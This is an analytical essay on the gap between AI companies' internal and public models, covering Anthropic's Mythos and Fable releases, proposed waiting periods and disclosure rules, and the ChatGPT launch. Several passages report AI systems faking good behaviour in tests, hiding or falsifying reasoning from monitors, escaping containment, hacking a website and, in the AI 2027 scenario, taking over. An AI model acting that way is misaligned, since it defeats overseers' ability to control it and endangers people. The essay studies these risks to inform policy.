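The public gained access to comparable capability on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched, according to mythos.one, an informal website about the models. Fable was for general use and Mythos for approved organisations, as with the later 5.2 models. By the June launch, Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview for 15 weeks. The rest of the world had known about it for nine weeks, less than the 90 days researchers conventionally allow for repairing a single flaw.

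So Anthropic waited for safeguards on the model, not for the world's software to be safe. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Fable went on sale 18 days later. Anthropic says that by then it had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

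Safeguards of this kind do protect people, but only from misuse of Fable. The next developer's model could still find the unpatched flaws, and that model might be an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. Open-weight models trail in hacking skills, so defenders still had some time after June, but their work was not finished when Fable launched.

### The US government steps in

Three days after the launch, the US government also tried to hold models back. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known use of US export controls for this purpose.

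Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would practically stop new releases. It still wanted the government to have the legal power to block unsafe releases, under a clear and transparent process.

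The government first let approved organisations have Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed in those 18 days. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The delay was hardly a buffer, because the order took the models away from defenders as well as attackers and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the danger.

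The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch, the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to about 20 government-approved companies. The administration reportedly wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). An executive order earlier that month had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give them new models up to 30 days early, according to Fortune (2026).

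This was closer to what Toner had in mind, because 20 companies could use the delay to repair software. But they couldn't repair much of the world's software in a few weeks. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview as a short-term step towards general release but objected to making it the norm, partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

### Is access for a chosen few enough?

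OpenAI's complaint points to the main objection to restricted access. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release. Wide use shows what a model can do, and public release reaches defenders no company would think to invite. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

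Anthropic's figures give this some support. In May it reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two models, because the customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. But it suggests that a weaker model available to many users can lead to more fixes than a stronger one whose reports go to overworked volunteers.

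Some capabilities favour attackers, at least at first. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it and wait for users to install the patch. AI Futures Notes concedes that delay is probably good against misuse in the short term, once models pose a real risk of catastrophe. It expects defenders to be at a greater disadvantage in biology than in hacking. A vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a patch, so a delay of a few months may not be long enough.

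AI Futures Notes also suggests that refusing dangerous requests does less harm to defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. Few people who protect the public from disease need a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, but people who protect networks constantly need to look for flaws. A developer can therefore hold back some abilities instead of the whole model. Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, while other customers use its models with the full safeguards. Ordinary users can still learn most of what a model can do, though many complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much.

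A developer could go further and always keep its public models well behind its internal ones, to give defenders the greatest possible advantage. AI Futures Notes accepts that this might be the best policy against misuse over the next few years, but it would be expensive and would widen the gap between internal and public models. It would also require unbroken discipline, because if a company or government gave way once, the public would get several steps of progress in a single release.

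## The case against using powerful models internally before the public has them

A developer that holds a model back from the public can still use it internally, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. One of the most valuable uses of such a model is AI research, in which the model helps to build its successor, and the successor helps to build the next. If this recursive self-improvement works well, F rises faster and faster while the public sees nothing new, so a delay meant to protect the public could leave it further behind.

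### Why a check before release may come too late

AI Futures Notes makes this argument with a simplified model of a takeover, in which either an AI system or a few people who control one seize power. The model is a loop with two steps. First, a company uses a new AI internally for AI research, and the AI develops a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does so then. Otherwise the company uses it for AI research, and the loop starts again.

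Even thorough testing before release may come too late if a company has already used an AI internally to build its successor, because the successor's goals depend on the AI that built it. If that AI had goals its developers never intended, or was loyal only to a few executives, it has already had the chance to pass on those goals or that loyalty. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 takes over all AI research at its company in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which doesn't share the human developers' goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have stopped it.

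A company could try to keep a dangerous successor in-house forever. AI Futures Notes doubts this would work, because a sufficiently capable AI might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights. And the company would be under enormous pressure to sell something so useful before a rival did. An AI this capable might also get past a check before internal use, so the argument works best if the check comes several generations earlier, while the AI is still weak enough for people to catch. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

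Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has made a related case against training advanced AI in secret. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo similarly expects the Chinese government to find out about secret AI projects while the American public does not. Among other measures, Kokotajlo proposes that a company give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it is still using internally.

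Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked at what secret progress would do to everyone else's preparations. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that for a decade outsiders could watch AI improve and extrapolate. That becomes harder if AI speeds up AI research and the results stay inside the company. Their example starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a year later developers need a third of the computing to reach the same performance. Suppose that internal AI raises this to nine times a year. The time *t* needed for what used to be a year of progress is then given by

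9^t = 3, so t = ½

and a year of progress takes six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because 9 is 3 squared, it only doubles the speed. If the speed really tripled, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient each year, and a year of progress would take four months.

Outsiders might not notice such a surge, because a company can run better algorithms on chips it already has instead of building new data centres. Stix and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". They also worry that an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the world's best AI could gain a great deal of power before any regulator knew it existed.

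All these arguments depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and the evidence for that is mixed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in the autumn it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. That ratio measures the amount of work, though, and much of the agents' work may be worth little. Company data collected by Naam suggests that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, so a large speedup may be further away than these critics fear.

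### How far ahead are the internal models?

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the gap between internal and public models, and even counting the weeks until release is hard. Mythos took 15 weeks to reach the public if Fable counts as its release. AI Futures Notes, written while Fable was switched off, put the delay at four months and still growing.

The most systematic attempt to measure the gap in terms of capability is Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, which uses a METR chart scoring Anthropic's internal and public models on a capability index. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for Fable's suspension. Converting points into months would require knowing how many points the frontier gains each month. The estimate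 covers only one company, and it leaves out any time when only a small team had access to a model, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote in September that the Astra model had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said productivity had risen so much that the company had moved some of its plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes this as evidence of what a company gains by using its best model first. It is decent evidence of that, although managers tend to praise their own products. But the six months refer to product plans, so they aren't an estimate of how far Astra was ahead of the public models.

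The insiders who told Mills on 24 November that the unreleased models were far more powerful also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. In internal tests, they said, the new models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. The most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Besides the Riemann proof, the article mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models that were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

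Results like these prove that stronger models exist, and they set a minimum for F, since a model can do at least what it has already done, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't tell from these results how long the company had the model, or whether a public model could have done the same with as much computing. The evidence fits a gap of a few months at Anthropic for most of 2026. There is no reliable estimate for OpenAI or for the models that alarmed insiders in November.

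Patel expects the gap to grow because releasing a model takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research. The company has to build safeguards and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and teach the model skills such as designing slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one puts another group of workers out of work, whereas private research provokes nobody. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first may care little about selling slightly more of its current product. But companies have data centres to pay for and would lose customers to any rival with a better public model, so they are unlikely to stop releasing altogether while the race is close.

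There are already signs that Patel is right about the direction. Mills reports that both companies are debating internally whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In response to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Constantin reports that some launches have slipped as a result. If internal use continues in the meantime, both policies widen F − H.

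### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, he outlined a US law to bring this about (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would include a waiting period during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

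Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. Amodei called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security.

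A wait slows research less than its length suggests, because the company carries on with its previous model. Suppose the new model would let a company do research at speed *s*(new), while the old one allows *s*(old). A wait of *w* days then costs

days lost = w × (1 − s(old) ÷ s(new))

If the old model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast, waiting 60 days to use the new model sets research back 15 days, and waiting 14 days sets it back three and a half. The loss recurs with every generation, and it is larger when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when caution matters most.

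Two groups have estimated the total delay. Lifland (2026) did so in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same organisation's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
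|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Their agreement is little evidence that they are right, since both use the same model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. The estimates for the longer wait are on the high side, because Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which a real law might not achieve. Postponing the start of training by six weeks seems to matter even less, with a delay of only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

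Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock observe that the proposed wait would add far less time than that. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is much angrier, assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. Even then, six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, because their model assumes research continues during the waits.

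Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without its competitors, which Häggström considers indefensible for a company that might be about to destroy the world. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that even postponing the training was a real sacrifice, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point, but the delay is still short. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China.

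By itself, the waiting period also does little to reduce the overhang. It holds back F slightly, but it doesn't require the company to show anyone the new model, so P need not change.

### Patel's amendment

Patel would keep Amodei's waiting period but require the model to be public during it. No company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for 90 days. Brinton had proposed something similar a week earlier, and AI Futures Notes leans toward a similar rule for models close to automating AI research.

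The case of Mythos shows how much difference this makes. Staff got wide access on 24 February 2026, and Fable went on sale on 9 June. Counting from those dates, each rule would have let Anthropic use Mythos to help build its successor from a different day:

| Rule | Earliest use for building a successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
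| Patel's 90 days in public | 7 September |

Even the 90-day version of Amodei's wait would have ended two weeks before the public could use Fable. Under Patel's rule, everybody would have had the summer to find out what the model could do before it contributed to the next one.

Patel accepts that companies need time to make a model honest and build safeguards before release, and the public version could have more safeguards than the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available. The rule wouldn't eliminate the gap between internal and public models, because it guarantees only that the public knows the models used for AI research. A company could keep a successor secret for as long as it liked and still use it to prove theorems, look for software flaws or trade shares.

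Some of the insiders in Mills think the best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that in that case they are far too dangerous to use for AI research, and compares a company that does so to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. On this view, the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If its monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, they won't catch a group of AI agents secretly tampering with the next generation's training data.

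This argument is convincing when the company fears the model itself, but weaker when it fears the users. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few thousand vetted employees and dangerous with a hundred million strangers, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a way past its safeguards. Catching those people is a different task from catching a disobedient model, and a company might be good at one and bad at the other. The argument's strength therefore depends on which problem the companies have, and the accounts differ. The sources in Mills describe models that are hard to control, which supports Patel. Anthropic's stated reason for pausing releases is that its misuse classifiers need to improve, which does not support Patel's argument.

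Even in the second case, Anthropic concedes part of the critics' point. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Internal models can also be riskier than public ones built from the same weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often let researchers use versions trained to comply with any request. Companies may also allow internal models to change experimental code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

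One argument for internal use first is that the company can find out whether the model is trustworthy. AI Futures Notes accepts that this argument has some force but says companies would do better to learn this somewhere with less at stake than AI research.

### Would releasing the best models help rivals?

According to AI Futures Notes, the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that competitors can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. This brings dangerous AI closer and shortens the leading company's head start, which it might otherwise use to proceed more cautiously. The post tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are still greater.

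Companies can reduce this drawback by making the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. Anthropic has begun to try this, and Patel thinks it might be sensible because it would stop foreign competitors from running their own loop on an American model while its developer is still waiting. But it would undermine the purpose of the release, because the public could test the model's poetry, legal work and most of its programming, but not the ability that determines how fast the next model arrives. If institutions judged the model by what they could try, P would stay too low where the overhang is most dangerous.

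Publishing facts about a model can also help rivals, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Competitors can learn from good results which line of research to pursue, and can use them to persuade investors to fund it. A company acting alone therefore has good reasons to stay quiet. If a law required every company to publish, each would learn from its rivals as well as help them. It isn't clear whether this would speed up the whole field. Kokotajlo's view that rivals are already racing as hard as they can implies that it wouldn't do so by much, but shared discoveries could speed up research even among people who can't try any harder.

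### What outsiders could learn without a release

Outsiders can also learn about internal models from the companies' reports to them or to regulators. Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat internal use:

- The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those developed and used solely for scientific research.
- California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days.
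- New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.
- A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and weights, but they could enforce it only once a company had released a system to outsiders.

The two state laws go furthest, but they leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined, and no independent body verifies the reports. The companies send regulators confidential summaries without the underlying test results. All four also suit products that change at discrete moments, whereas a company may retrain an internal model continuously. If AI research speeds up a lot, a company could complete much of the work on a new model generation between two quarterly reports.

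AI Futures Notes suggests that such laws may even do harm. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model, and extra requirements at release make it more attractive to keep a model internal. The post raises the same concern about liability for damage, since internal use seldom harms anyone directly and so would seldom lead to a lawsuit. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability alongside new legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own. The obvious way to reconcile these views is to impose equally heavy duties on internal use. Amodei's outline moves in that direction, with a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

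*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and how much of the company's internal computing they use. Developers would also publish benchmark scores after every major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner, and describe where an internal model is substantially ahead of the public ones. That description would be the closest thing yet to an official figure for F − H. The scores may not stay informative for long, because the best models are approaching the maximum on some of the relevant benchmarks.

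Companies would probably object that disclosure would reveal new training runs and research strategy to rivals. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or auditors. They point out that Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos while withholding the model, and reported that it had made the company's staff about four times as productive on average. So developers can disclose a model's capabilities without releasing it, at least when they want to.

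Embedded evaluators would see more than any report contains. Amodei proposes requiring every frontier company to give independent inspectors roughly the same access as employees, so they can check whether safety measures work as described. He says that Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Inspectors can test a model's ability to do AI research even if the public version refuses to do it, which would address the biggest weakness in Patel's scheme. Relying on inspectors would also avoid most of the risk of misuse. But a handful of people can't discover everything that millions of users would, and, as METR's redacted assessment in October showed, they may not be able to publish the evidence that persuaded them.

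## What was hidden and what was overlooked before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and schools, regulators and lawmakers were soon scrambling to respond. The launch is a good test of the argument that secret progress causes shocks, because OpenAI was then holding back a far stronger model, GPT-4. But ChatGPT ran on a weaker model, and software developers had been able to use very similar ones for most of the year.

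### What was already on sale

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an application programming interface, or API, which lets developers send text to a model from their own software and get text back. The company added InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions, in January 2022 and the GPT-3.5 models later that year. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training in conversation.

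Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT and its predecessors got similar scores on standard benchmarks. Companies usually exaggerate how new their products are, so these statements from OpenAI's own staff are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT was not a great technical leap.

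| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 appears | Developers, through the API |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT | Developers, through the API |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 finishes training | OpenAI, and within months developers |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training | OpenAI and its testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Anyone, free |
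| February 2023 | Microsoft previews its Bing chatbot, which runs on an early version of GPT-4 | People who joined the preview |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The public |

Developers learned a good deal from the API, and OpenAI learned from watching them, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn (*The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023) that the company had no idea GPT-3 would be popular for writing code until customers started using it that way. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. But OpenAI hadn't pitched any of these models to the general public, so most people learned nothing from them.

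### What the companies held back

Schulman told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an idea of how large the hidden step was:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (school maths problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
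| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48.1% | 67.0% |

On the maths problems, GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth as many mistakes. That result somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had included practice problems from the same collection in its training. OpenAI ran these tests on a version of GPT-4 not yet trained with human feedback, so the scores should be a reasonable guide to what the company had in August.

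GPT-4 was not yet a usable product, though. Schulman recalls that early versions occasionally gave amazing answers but also made a lot up, and that some of their output was "pretty unhinged". GPT-4 wasn't entirely secret either. Kahn reported in January 2023 that OpenAI was testing a more powerful model called GPT-4, and according to Heaven, many people assumed by early March that Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on it. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that Bing had been using GPT-4 since the preview began in early February.

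Google had published papers about its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, so specialists knew they existed, but the public couldn't use them. Kahn writes that Google feared that misuse of LaMDA would damage its reputation. Schulman, judging from the papers, thought these systems were mostly for fun, and better at playing a character than at useful work such as tidying up code.

Anthropic also had an unreleased chatbot. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* reports that rumours about this chatbot pushed OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT in a hurry. This is weak evidence, because the article is a summary of a longer account of the launch.

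### Why a chat window made such a difference

A language model's basic training teaches it to continue text. An early model might respond to a question with more questions, so users had to write elaborate prompts with examples of the answers they wanted. InstructGPT removed much of this difficulty. OpenAI asked people which of the model's responses they preferred, then trained the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

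OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT, but the people giving feedback had an easier job. Schulman told Patel that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task, which made it hard for both the model and the people judging it. In a conversation, everyone had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. The resulting model was more consistent and more accurate about its own limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or ordered a taxi, and OpenAI fixed this with only about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things.

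This kind of training seems to make a model easier to use without making it know much more. On a set of multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before its training with human feedback and 74.0% afterwards, according to its technical report.

In an interview with Manke for the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman gave three reasons why ChatGPT caught on. It was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it made up slightly less, and people showed one another what it could do, which gave others ideas for using it. It was also free, and Altman announced it with a link where anyone could sign up.

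The lower error rate may have mattered more than it sounds. OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus recalled in a post quoted by Business Insider that Meta had taken its Galactica bot offline just a week before ChatGPT's launch, after it produced false information. Public access to a model is evidently not enough if the model makes too many mistakes.

Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT from what OpenAI already offered. Schulman thought a chat interface on an instruction-following model OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close", although that model was worse at sticking to facts. Retraining GPT-3.5 into a good chatbot would have been harder because it required several rounds of correcting the model's answers and training it again. So most of what impressed people in December was latent capability in models already on sale. The launch raised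 H, the ability of the best hosted model, only a little but raised P enormously.

### Why OpenAI was surprised too

OpenAI's staff knew better than anyone what their models could do, but they didn't expect the reaction to ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke that nobody at the company was very excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model because GPT-4 already existed. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried the chatbot before the launch, and they basically liked it but didn't rave about it.

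Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people testing the chatbot hadn't been sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI set the project aside for a while and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. It then released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison reposted. Some who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

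Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. Both were recalling their expectations after they knew the outcome, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the betting pool.

The staff seem to have compared ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the public didn't compare it with any other model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work on the models "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". The same habit affected the safety review. The team found that ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 already produced the same ones, so nobody treated the chatbot as a new risk. This was a sensible judgement about the model's abilities, but the team didn't consider the effect of tens of millions of people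 using them.

### Measuring the surprise

ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public in different ways, 15 weeks apart. In November 2022, people discovered an ability that had been on sale for months, which reduced H − P. With GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed an ability it had been holding back, which reduced F − H. The model appeared first through Bing in February 2023 and then under its own name in March. Early user numbers and share prices in December can only reflect the first surprise, while a survey from October 2023 reflects both.

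The figure of a million users in five days comes from tweets by OpenAI's leaders. Most accounts add that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, but this is an estimate by the investment bank UBS. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) explains that UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Similarweb put the average for January at about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than twice the level in December. The think tank ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives a UBS figure of 57 million users for the end of December.

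Estimates like these could easily be wrong by tens of millions. But TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, so ChatGPT's growth would have been extraordinary even if UBS's estimate was twice the true number. Interest also lasted, and by July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues.

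User numbers measure surprise only indirectly, because people can try a free chatbot without changing their minds about AI. Investors' reactions are more informative, because investors lose money if they misjudge a technology.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied which American companies' shares rose after the launch. They had a language model judge whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks across 923 occupations. They used these judgments to calculate how exposed each occupation was, and then used millions of public profiles showing who works where to calculate how exposed each company was. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

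From 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed companies earned 0.44 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed, which adds up to almost 5% over the 11 trading days. The gap followed no obvious earlier trend in the same direction and did not reverse afterwards. It also appeared within individual industries and persisted when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out technology companies, so enthusiasm for companies that sell AI doesn't fully explain it. Adjusting for five standard factors that affect share prices reduced the gap to 0.35 points a day, according to the asset manager Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*.

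Mirova points out that the study's two-week window could be challenged, and that its results depend on a language model classifying tasks correctly. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, worries that part of the conclusion is built into the method. If a task counts as exposed when ChatGPT makes it much faster, the method may mostly pick out tasks where AI can replace workers, and the paper then concludes that companies gained because AI would replace workers. This is a good objection to the paper's explanation, but it matters less for the finding that prices moved. Whelan (2025), also commenting on the paper, argues that one event can't support strong claims about new technology and company values, and suggests testing the method on other events, such as the release of DeepSeek's model.

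Investors who fully understood what GPT-3.5 could do should have learned little from a chatbot built on it about which companies AI would affect. The simplest reading of the share price movements is therefore that even professionals had overlooked a capability that was on sale. But the launch also showed that huge numbers of ordinary people would use such a tool, which OpenAI itself hadn't known. We can't tell from the share prices how much each discovery moved them.

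AI researchers should have been harder to surprise than investors. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They repeated questions from surveys in 2016 and 2022, including when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do so for every occupation.

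| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, it moved a further 13 years.

The dates are not very reliable. The two questions describe almost the same event, yet their answers are about 70 years apart. Wording also made a big difference within the first question. The even-odds date was 34 years away when the survey asked some researchers for the probability by a given year, but only 17 years away when it asked others for the year at a given probability. Even 34 years was less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast, so wording alone can't explain the shift.

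A change in who answered probably can't explain the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results either. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, and drew on six conferences and journals, while the 2022 survey drew on two conferences. But where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

It is harder to say what changed the researchers' minds. By October 2023 they had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4, several rival chatbots and two well-publicised letters about AI safety. Their predictions about specific tasks had changed much less than their predictions about AI as a whole. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the pattern looks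 more like a change in general outlook than a sudden discovery of what existing systems could do.

The new forecasts were also much too slow in at least one case. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Alpöge found a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude three years later, in November 2026.

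### How much of the shock can secrecy explain?

Secrecy probably explains very little of the shock in November 2022. If OpenAI had put GPT-4 on its API as soon as it finished training that August, developers would have been impressed, but the public would probably have overlooked it, just as they had overlooked GPT-3.5 on the API. Somebody would eventually have turned GPT-4 into a good chatbot. The public would then have met a much stronger model all at once, and the shock might have been bigger.

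The case for blaming secrecy is strongest for chatbots. If Google had opened LaMDA to the public, or OpenAI had launched a cruder ChatGPT early in 2022, people could have got used to a weaker model first. That might have helped, but a cruder chatbot could also have failed, as Galactica did. Schulman thought ChatGPT's error rate was only just low enough for people to tolerate. If the public ignores every model below some level of quality, the first one above it will surprise people no matter how many weaker ones companies have released.

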